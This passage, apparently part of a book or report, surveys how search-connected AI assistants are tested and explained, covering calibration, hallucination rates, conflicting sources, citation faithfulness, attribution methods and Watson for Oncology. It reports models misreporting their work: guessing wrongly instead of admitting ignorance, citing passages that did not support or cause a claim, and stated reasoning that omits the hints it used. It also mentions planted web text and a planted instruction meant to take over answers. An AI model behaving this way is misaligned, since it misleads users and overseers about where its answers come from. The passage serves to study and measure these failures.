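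The experiments with misleading documents and copied lies showed that such text can have large effects once it reaches a model. But the researchers gave the models the text directly, so the experiments didn't measure how often planted text gets through a real search engine.

Getting a page into the sources doesn't guarantee that it will affect the answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored how similar two lists were from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top items. Pairs of ChatGPT's answers to the same question averaged 0.73. The average rose only to 0.82 when both answers also came from the same search query and cited the same websites.

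This variation makes planted text harder to study and detect. If an assistant recommends a different product after a company edits its website, the edit may have caused the change, or the answer may have changed by chance. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues therefore recommend testing many questions, each before and after the edit. A designer who suspects planted text needs the same kind of comparison but may have no record of the earlier answers.

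The most thorough protection is to search only a corpus that the designer has checked, or a short list of trusted websites. The assistant then can't use anything published elsewhere, including corrections and new research. Filters keep more of the web available but let some planted text through. For example, the copy detector that Metales and colleagues tested missed articles that language models had reworded. Unlike rounding errors, planted text can also change in response to a fix, because the people who write it can study the new filter.

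## How such systems are tested

Designers who can't foresee a system's answers can still test it on questions whose answers they know. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions the system gets right. But if two systems are equally accurate and only one gives low confidence to its wrong answers, that one can be much more useful.

### Watson's curve

*Jeopardy!* players lose money for wrong answers, so Watson did better to stay silent on clues it would probably get wrong. Ferrucci and colleagues therefore measured both percent answered, the share of questions the system chooses to answer, and precision, the share of those answers that are right. Watson answered when its confidence was above a threshold. A higher threshold meant fewer answers and, as long as confidence was at least somewhat related to correctness, higher precision. Plotting precision against percent answered at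 every threshold gives a curve.

Ferrucci and colleagues explain the curve with two imaginary systems, each with 40% accuracy. The first gives every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one. If it answers only the 50 questions out of 100 on which it is most confident, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong, so its precision is 80%. The second system's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its precision stays at 40% however few questions it answers, and its curve is flat.

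IBM's older system, PIQUANT, had a precision of 47% on the 5% of *Jeopardy!* clues where it was most confident, and 13% over all the clues. When Watson answered 70% of the questions, its precision was about 70% by the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. The team measured both figures on questions it had set aside for testing. At the 2010 level, Watson would answer 70 out of 100 new clues, getting about 60 right and 10 wrong, and leave the other 30 unanswered.

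### Calibration and abstention

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving them all would leave the curve unchanged, but a doctor who read "45%" next to answers that were right 90% of the time would ignore good advice. To measure calibration, testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If a system averages 90% confidence over a group of 200 answers and gets 150 (75%) right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in that group. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant background text, GPT-3.5's average confidence was 18 percentage points above its accuracy both with and without that text.

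Good calibration is not enough either. Ferrucci and colleagues' second imaginary system would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 40%, but nobody could use that number to choose which answers to trust.

A user who wants the system to abstain needs both properties, because the right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer is worth g, a wrong one costs c, and silence is worth nothing. Answering pays on average if the confidence p satisfies

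p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (g + c)

A player wins or loses the same amount on an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, before accounting for the other players and the state of the game. If a hospital considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right one is good, its threshold is 90%. A system that is 15 percentage points overconfident at this level would answer many questions that the hospital would prefer it to leave unanswered.

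### How often current models guess

A language model can abstain by replying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how often models do this. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis asks each question once.

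Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted it didn't know. The table adds results from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

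| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even if most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79% at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Out of every 100 questions, then, there are 21 that it doesn't get right, and it answers about 12 of those wrongly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. In Watson's terms, leaving aside partly right answers, Fable answers about 91% of the questions with a precision of about 87%.

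A model can have a low rate without knowing much, because one that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%.

The rate can also change sharply from one model to its successor. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, although accuracy rose only modestly. An application that relied on the older model to attempt nearly every question would get far more refusals from the newer one. The 51% for GPT-6 Astra cannot be compared directly with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis revised the test between the two measurements, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones.

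All of these figures measure recall, meaning what a model can answer from stored knowledge. They do not show how well it uses retrieved documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test, a model with web search still needs stored knowledge to choose what to search for. If a user asks about MCP and clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a search for "Multi Client Persistence" will not help. But a model that often guesses without documents may abstain properly when given five passages that don't contain the answer, or the reverse. Measuring this requires a test that varies the documents.

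### Changing one thing at a time

To learn what an answer depends on, which an average score can't show, testers run the system twice and change one thing between the runs. They have to decide beforehand what effect the change should have.

| Change | What to expect from a good system |
|---|---|
| Remove a component | Accuracy falls by as much as the component added to the others |
| Edit a fact in a document | The answer changes if that document was the best evidence |
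| Swap the order of the documents | The answer stays the same |
| Reword the question | The answer stays the same |

When components overlap, as Watson's scorers did, removing them one at a time can make each one look useless, so testers also need to remove whole groups.

*ConflictScore* draws on two existing test sets with edited documents, ContraQA and MacNoise. One MacNoise question asks who wrote *Dreams from My Father*, published in 1995. Some of its passages name Barack Obama, and others name a false author, such as Joe Biden. A model that answers "Joe Biden" after reading only edited passages is using its documents faithfully, while one that answers "Barack Obama" is relying on stored knowledge. Which answer counts as a failure depends on the system's purpose. A company whose assistant must follow the latest internal price list wants it to rely on the documents, even if the model saw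 an older price in training.

When testers study the effects of order and wording, they can also repeat the unchanged questions to measure how many answers change by chance. If 8 out of 100 answers change on repetition and 20 change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 12 of the changes.

### Scoring answers when sources disagree

An assistant's answer often makes several claims, and the retrieved documents may disagree about some of them. Many existing measures of support don't detect this disagreement because they treat all the documents as one source. FactScore, a widely used measure, counts a claim as supported if any document supports it. When researchers asked the search assistant Perplexity in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated, it found documents on both sides but answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. The answer left out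 exceptions such as severe allergies, yet it could get a perfect score for support.

*ConflictScore* proposes a measure of the same name that keeps the documents separate. A language model first splits the answer into short factual claims. It then compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Two formulas summarise the labels:

CS-C = claims that some documents support and others contradict / all claims

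CS-R = average over all claims of: contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower CS-C and CS-R scores are better. In the researchers' example, an answer makes six claims, and the documents disagree about four of them, so its CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. Its CS-R is 0.38. FactScore would give the same answer a perfect 1.0, because each claim has at least one supporting document.

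CS-C treats a claim the same whether the documents split five to five or nine to one, while CS-R is 0.5 for the even split and 0.1 when nine documents support the claim and one contradicts it. An answer can lower both scores by stating the exceptions, because the researchers count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. For example, documents on both sides can count as supporting the claim that vaccination is right for most people but not for those with certain allergies.

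Neither formula replaces a test of accuracy. CS-C gives its best score, 0, when all the documents contradict every claim in an answer, because the documents then agree with each other.

The researchers checked the labelling on 2,293 examples for which they already knew whether the documents conflicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93% correctly and found 90% of the conflicts. Of the 50 errors the researchers examined by hand, 28 were mistakes or outdated answers in the test data. In 11 others, a single document contained statements that supported different conclusions. For example, one article about cats reported research suggesting that they can read human emotions, but ended by saying there is no evidence that they can read thoughts or emotions.

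They then used the measure on three models. They took 100 contested questions from ConflictingQA, the dataset by Wan and colleagues, and asked each model for a three-paragraph report on each question's subject, based on the conflicting passages. The request had three versions. The first did not mention disagreement, the second asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and the third gave detailed rules, such as naming the source of each piece of information and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed. The table gives the average CS-C.

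| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance barely helped. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by one passage but still conflicted with at least one other, and Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules than with no instruction. CS-R followed the same pattern.

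The measure may explain part of the poor result. A model that follows the detailed rules might write that one study found a link and another found none. A reader would call this balanced, but the program can split it into two claims, each supported by some passages and contradicted by others, and count both against the report. The experiment doesn't show how much of the poor result comes from the models rather than from this way of counting. The sample is also small, with 100 reports on one type of question.

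Better evidence for ConflictScore is that it helps models correct their answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the right one of two answers 84.9% of the time after reading ten search results. Telling it to pay attention to the evidence raised its accuracy to 86.8%. Showing it the conflicts that ConflictScore had found in its first response and asking it to answer again raised its accuracy to 89.0%. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. Three other models improved by smaller amounts.

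ConflictScore can reveal that sources disagree, but it counts documents without assessing their reliability. In a question about Singapore, the right option was that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal. A model chose it, but after the feedback it switched to the option that chewing gum is illegal, because several authoritative-looking documents supported that view. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it compares every claim with every document.

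### Predicting errors question by question

These tests examine answers that the system has already given, but someone deciding whether to use the system would rather have a forecast for the next question. One of the predictors that Zhou and colleagues describe is a separate model that can make this forecast. Testers run the system on many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the predictor to forecast the mark. The predictor can use information that the system never receives, such as how complex the question is or whether a more powerful system failed on it.

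Zhou and colleagues give the example of a team that wants language models to put messy data into a standard format. For each item, a predictor picks the cheapest model that is likely to succeed, and the team handles the item itself if there is none. Another predictor might block prompts that are likely to lead a model to produce unsafe content.

Testers can judge a predictor with the same kind of curve that IBM used for Watson. They remove the questions that the system is forecast to be least likely to answer correctly, then plot its accuracy on the rest against the share removed. Unlike Watson's confidence, these forecasts are available before the system starts work. For a system that is right 80% of the time, a useful predictor also needs a Brier loss below 0.16, which is the loss from always forecasting 80%.

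The predictor must also work on unfamiliar questions, which is harder. System A, the assistant described earlier, is wrong only about drugs approved in the current year. If testers train a predictor on questions from 2025, two rules fit their data perfectly: "the answer is wrong if the drug was approved in 2025" and "the answer is wrong if the drug was approved this year". Both rules also have a loss of 0 on any 2025 questions the testers hold back to check the predictor.

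The two rules give different forecasts in 2026. Suppose a fifth of the new questions concern drugs approved in 2026 and a tenth concern drugs approved in 2025. The first rule forecasts that the assistant will succeed on the 2026 drugs, where it fails, and fail on the 2025 drugs, where it now succeeds. This rule is completely wrong on 30% of the questions, so its loss is 0.30, almost twice that of the forecaster who always says 80%, while the second rule's loss is still 0.

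Testers could have exposed the first rule by training the predictor on questions from 2024 and testing it on questions from 2025. Holding back questions at random would not have exposed it. Similarly, a predictor meant for questions about children's medicine needs to be tested on a field of medicine that was missing from its training data. The reported accuracy of such a predictor is of little use without a description of how the test questions differed from the training questions.

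### What 3,000 tests without a failure can rule out

Some failures are so serious that an average is beside the point, such as a recommendation of ten times the safe dose. Suppose testers ask an assistant 3,000 different questions about doses and find no such failure. If the true failure rate is p and the questions are a random sample of those that users will ask, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at the usual 95% level:

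(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A failure rate of 0.1% means up to 1,000 failures in a million queries. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but a test of this size with no failures can't show that. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million queries |
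|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The current AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions, which is enough to estimate average accuracy. If the questions are a random sample, Fable's accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But 3,000 questions are too few to reliably detect failures that occur once in 10,000 queries. A test of that size would miss them entirely about three times out of four.

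The bound is also weaker for any particular group of users. If only 50 of the 3,000 dose questions concern newborns and the system fails none of them, its failure rate for that group could still be almost 6%.

Testers can't reach the required number of tests by repeating questions. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but Gupta and colleagues found that failures concentrate in particular questions. If an assistant always fails on certain questions, repeats don't increase the chance of finding one, and the bound on the failure rate is about 1%, the same as for 300 tests. Repeats do help testers find questions on which the assistant fails only sometimes.

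A person or a program also has to detect each failure. If a language model grades the answers and misses half of the dangerous ones, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that real questions resemble the test questions. Ferrucci and colleagues report that when IBM's team first tried DeepQA on the TREC questions in 2008, the system answered only about 35% of them correctly, compared with more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues. Testing it on more *Jeopardy!* clues would not have revealed this difference.

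Finally, the bound applies only to the system as it was during the test. Lewis and colleagues' experiment on political offices showed how far accuracy can fall when a corpus no longer matches the world, and a new model or search index can also change the answers. A hospital that updates its assistant's corpus every week and wants to maintain the 0.1% bound from testing alone would need to run 3,000 new tests each week without a failure. The corpus of an assistant that searches the live web may change before the tests are finished.

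## How the answers are explained

Tests can show how often an assistant is wrong, but a pharmacist reading one of its answers may want to know where that answer came from. A faithful explanation describes what produced the answer. An explanation can sound convincing without being faithful, because it is easy to think of a plausible reason for almost any answer. Faithful explanations should also help people predict answers. Someone who knows that an assistant took a dose from a particular page can expect a different answer if the page changes.

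### Watson's evidence profiles

IBM's engineers could explain Watson's answers with a chart that Ferrucci and colleagues call an evidence profile. The system sorted the many scores for a candidate answer into groups, such as location, dates, gender and source reliability, and combined the scores within each group. The engineers could then compare two candidates group by group.

Watson's formula added weighted scores, so an engineer could calculate exactly how much each group contributed to the gap between two candidates. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers for the question about Chile's longest land border. In this example, Bolivia led on popularity and Argentina led on the other three groups.

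| Group of scores | Argentina | Bolivia | Argentina's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Location | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Passage support | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Source reliability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Without the location scores, Argentina's lead would shrink to 0.1, so in this invented case the answer depends mostly on geography.

A profile like this is faithful because it uses the same scores that ranked the candidates. But it summarizes those scores by group, so opposing scores within a group can cancel each other out. Watson also used different weights for different classes of clue, so a profile for one border question was a better guide to other border questions than to puzzles.

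Readers could understand the groups because each scorer had a known purpose. A language model has no such scorers. A user could ask it for an evidence profile of Argentina and Bolivia, but it would generate the profile like any other text, with no separate scores to copy from.

### Citations

Search-connected assistants usually explain their answers with citations. The model generates a citation number the way it generates any other token, so the cited passage may not have influenced the sentence that cites it.

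*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so. The model may have taken the fact from that passage, or it may have used stored knowledge and then attached a passage that agreed. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

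Many citations don't support the claims they are attached to. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and supported the facts in the claim. The table shows four of the models, some of which now have successors.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
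|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the answer's claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the problem.

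These figures are probably somewhat too low, because the program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and the judge failed any claim it was unsure about. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with different results. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Results also depend on the checker. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker that reads only the beginning of each cited passage can report several times as many unsupported citations.

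A yes-or-no judgement of whether a source supports a claim can also hide partial support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), the language model GLM-5.1 checked 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers and trials made by three models, including itself. It found that 37.4% of the sources supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it. In *MagTrace* (2026), citations for a task about magnetic materials were worse when a model answered without searching. They were scored on whether the papers existed, were eligible and supported the claim, and the score was 0.425 from stored knowledge and 0.812 after a single search.

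### Whether the cited passage caused the claim

To test whether a citation is faithful, researchers have to change the passages given to the model and run it again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small Qwen model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about an episode of a Batman television series and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the passage about the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

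On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved to the altered passage in this way. The figure was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The model had not cited those passages for the same claims without the added words, so the added words caused the change. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported 57% for a similar test, but they used a different model and counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared.

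Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible reading of the result. Once the researchers had added the words, the passage contained part of the claim, so a model that cited it could have been following the instruction to use the passages. Either way, the citation was a poor guide to where the answer had come from.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points.

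Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the facts came from. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had relied on stored knowledge if it repeated the original.

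Across six small open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of these claims came from stored knowledge. In the four larger models, at least 89% of such claims still carried a citation. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so these citations pointed to text that contradicted the claim. The share of claims from stored knowledge depended on how believable the false date was. For one Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the original and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. A single figure for "claims from memory" therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

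The two experiments detect different failures. A model that takes a date from one passage but cites another can pass the test by Abbas and colleagues and fail Khan and Bhuyan's. A model that writes the date from stored knowledge and cites the most suitable passage can fail the first test and pass the second.

Automatic checks don't reliably catch these claims. Abbas and colleagues tested a standard program that judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from stored knowledge or from the passages. The best method they tried compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. Given one claim of each kind, it ranked them correctly 79% of the time on average. But at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from stored knowledge. It mainly detected facts that the model had stored, and the model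 often used the passage even for those facts.

Whether an unfaithful citation matters depends on what the user needs it for. A pharmacist checking a dose needs a page that supports the dose, whether or not the model used that page. A designer who plans to correct the answer by correcting the page needs to know that the page caused the answer.

### The model's own reasons

A user can also ask the assistant why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Zhou and colleagues warn that language models can imitate human explanations without giving the actual reasons for their answers. The mismatch between how models rate evidence and which evidence sways them is one reason to take this warning seriously.

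Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did.

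Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged 94.6% of the hints that hurt its answer and less than 2% of those that improved it.

Another test directly measures whether explanations help with prediction. Suppose an assistant advises against a drug and gives the patient's kidney disease as the reason. If that is the real reason, the advice should change for a similar patient with healthy kidneys. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this idea by having people and language models guess a model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. An increase in accuracy means the explanation helped, and a decrease means it misled them.

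Recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped predict the answers of every model it evaluated. It also found evidence that the explanations contained information about the model that an outside observer lacked. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended requests, and found that the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong.

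The difference may come from the questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* illustrates its method with a heart disease dataset, where the answer is one of a few categories and a reason such as high blood pressure also applies to the next patient. An odd reply to an open-ended request may have no such simple reason, in which case explanations would help least with the most surprising answers.

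### Removing passages

Researchers can avoid relying on the model's own account of its answer by removing text and measuring the effect on the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) starts with an answer that the model has already written. The program splits the source text into sentences, removes a random selection, and calculates how probable the same answer would be with the rest. After at least 32 rounds, it fits a formula that gives each sentence a weight. A sentence gets a large weight if the answer tends to be much less probable without it.

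Researchers can check this explanation's predictions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed other random selections of sentences and found that the weights predicted the effects well, and better than the alternatives they tried. In another test, they planted in the text an instruction meant to take control of the model's answer, and ContextCite gave it the largest weight more than 95% of the time. These predictions concern the same question with different text, so a user can't use them to predict how the model will answer a new question.

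The method works poorly when evidence is repeated. Suppose an assistant reads three passages and then advises against combining two drugs. Passage A is a regulator's warning, B is a news site's copy of it, and C is a general article about one of the drugs. The probabilities of this advice, given below, are invented.

| Passages the model reads | Probability of the advice |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
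| B and C (A removed) | 0.90 |
| A and C (B removed) | 0.90 |
| A and B (C removed) | 0.80 |
| C only | 0.30 |
| A only, B only | 0.80 |
| None | 0.20 |

Passages A and B contain the same warning, so removing either one alone doesn't change the probability, but removing both lowers it by 0.60. Removing C, the general article, lowers it by 0.10. Someone who removed only one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that the general article mattered most and the warning not at all.

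The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by adding the passages in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) explains. Passage A contributes 0.60 when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after, so its average is 0.30. B also gets 0.30, and C gets 0.10. These add up to 0.70, the full difference between reading all the passages and reading none.

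The averages credit the warning more fairly, but they still mislead anyone who uses them to predict the effect of removing one source. A reader would expect deleting the news story to lower the probability by 0.30, when it would have no effect. The averages also give B the same credit whether it copied A or confirmed the danger independently. *MaxShapley* (2025) notes that a system that rewards agreement between sources should do so only when the sources are independent.

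In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much real documents repeat facts. One of their questions asks what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34. For about a fifth of the questions in one standard test, a required fact also appeared outside the location that the test's makers had marked. Among questions about financial reports, the share was about half.

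The researchers then covered parts of the pages and asked again, using questions whose facts appeared in more than one place. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 32 of these correctly with nothing covered. It still got 94% of those right when only the marked location was covered, but 53% when every known copy was covered. The usual test, which covers only the marked location, would therefore have missed that the model depended on the fact for about 41% of the answers. For three smaller models, the figure was between 46% and 56%. Even covering every copy can't show which one the model had read.

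Removing passages is also an unreliable way to tell whether a model drew on retrieved text or stored knowledge. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on their set of claims from one Qwen model, it ranked a pair of claims correctly 51% of the time, no better than chance. If the model can supply a fact from stored knowledge, removing the passage may have little effect even when the model had used that passage.

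A related problem is how to decide what counts as influence. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, asked a small model whether two film-makers had the same nationality, and removed passages one at a time to see whether the output changed. The citations looked correct, but one cited passage had little influence, and removing each of seven uncited passages changed the output. This result comes from one question and one small model. The measure also counts any change in wording as influence, and its cut-off is set so that roughly half of the passages are labelled influential.

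### Training text and the network's internal parts

Removing retrieved passages can't show which training text a stored fact came from. In principle, researchers could delete a training document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Doing this for every document would take far too much computation, so they estimate the effects instead. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that researchers have applied simple formulas like ContextCite's both to training examples and to parts of the network.

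OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for long stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training text, and shows the user the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens within seconds. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and the tool needs the complete training text, which most companies keep private.

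Other researchers study the calculation inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, describes how a team at Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which units of the stand-in affected one another as the model responded to a prompt, then changed the matching activity in the real model to see whether the output changed as expected. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the team asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not how it had done the calculation.

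The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is far from routinely explaining every answer, but studies of a model's internals can show why other explanations fail. Abbas and colleagues cite van Dort and Heuss (2026), who found that in a model with eight billion parameters, the process that chose citations relied on shallow cues and ran in parallel with the one that produced the answer. This fits Khan and Bhuyan's finding that four copied words could move a citation without changing the answer.

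### Readable models or tested ones

Researchers disagree about whether high-stakes decisions need models that people can understand from the start, or whether good test results are enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defends the first view in her 2019 paper "Stop explaining black box machine learning models...", arguing that designers should build models that are "interpretable in the first place". A separate explanation can't match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which those are.

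Rudin also disputes the idea that readable models must be less accurate. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

The philosopher Alex John London defended judging medical AI by its tested accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, also from 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, relying on evidence that it worked. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can't replace a trial. London argues that if hospitals insisted on explanations, they might have to give up more accurate systems, and patients would be worse off. He wants developers to demonstrate a system's accuracy for a particular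 purpose, and hospitals to use it only for that purpose.

Rudin's argument is strongest where the input is a table with a few meaningful columns. With her rules, anyone can work out beforehand what the system will predict for a given person, although not whether the prediction will be right. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for answering open questions from millions of documents. MYCIN's rules were readable but covered only infections. Requiring a search-connected assistant to use a fully readable model would currently mean giving up most of what it can do.

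London's comparison with aspirin also has a weakness. A drug stays the same after its trial, but an assistant can change whenever its provider updates the model or someone edits a web page it reads. Drug trials also measure effects in patients, whereas a test of an assistant may measure only its answers to exam-style questions. A hospital following London's approach would therefore need to keep the system fixed or retest it after changes, and to test it on the work it will do.

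Zhou and colleagues are closer to London's view of what matters most. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, they care less about explaining the failure afterwards than about whether someone could have anticipated it. The experiments on stated reasons support their caution about explanations, since an explanation can sound specific and still make predictions worse. But anticipating failures in general doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a particular answer. A citation can help, because the doctor can open the cited page and may find, for example, that it concerns a different drug.

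A designer can also make part of the system readable. For example, a language model could find the relevant passages and draft the advice, and a hand-written rule could then block any dose above a published limit. Staff could predict exactly which doses the rule would block. They would still depend on test results and reading the sources for the rest of the advice.

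## Risks in medicine

Medicine has written rules for how much a study should count. A common ranking puts systematic reviews first, then single randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, then observational studies, and last individual case reports and expert opinion. In a systematic review, researchers collect the relevant studies on a question, check their quality and draw an overall conclusion. Many also use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, small samples or conflicting results.

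When several trials measure the same effect, reviewers often combine them in a weighted average. In the simplest version, a trial's weight depends on its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result:

pooled effect = Σ (effect / standard error²) / Σ (1 / standard error²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two small trials each find that a drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 patients, with a standard error of 5. A large trial finds that it prevents 1, with a standard error of 1. The small trials each get a weight of 0.04 and the large one gets 1, so the pooled effect is 1.8/1.08, or about 1.7 heart attacks prevented per 100 patients, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. A system that counted studies would report that two of the three trials found a statistically significant benefit.

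### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, IBM's best-known medical product, learned to weigh evidence mainly from doctors' opinions. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose specialists taught it which treatments they would choose. In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, the system had been trained on a small number of invented patients and the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

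The documents also described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, the system suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warned of serious bleeding. The hospital said that this was a test and that no real patient had received the advice.

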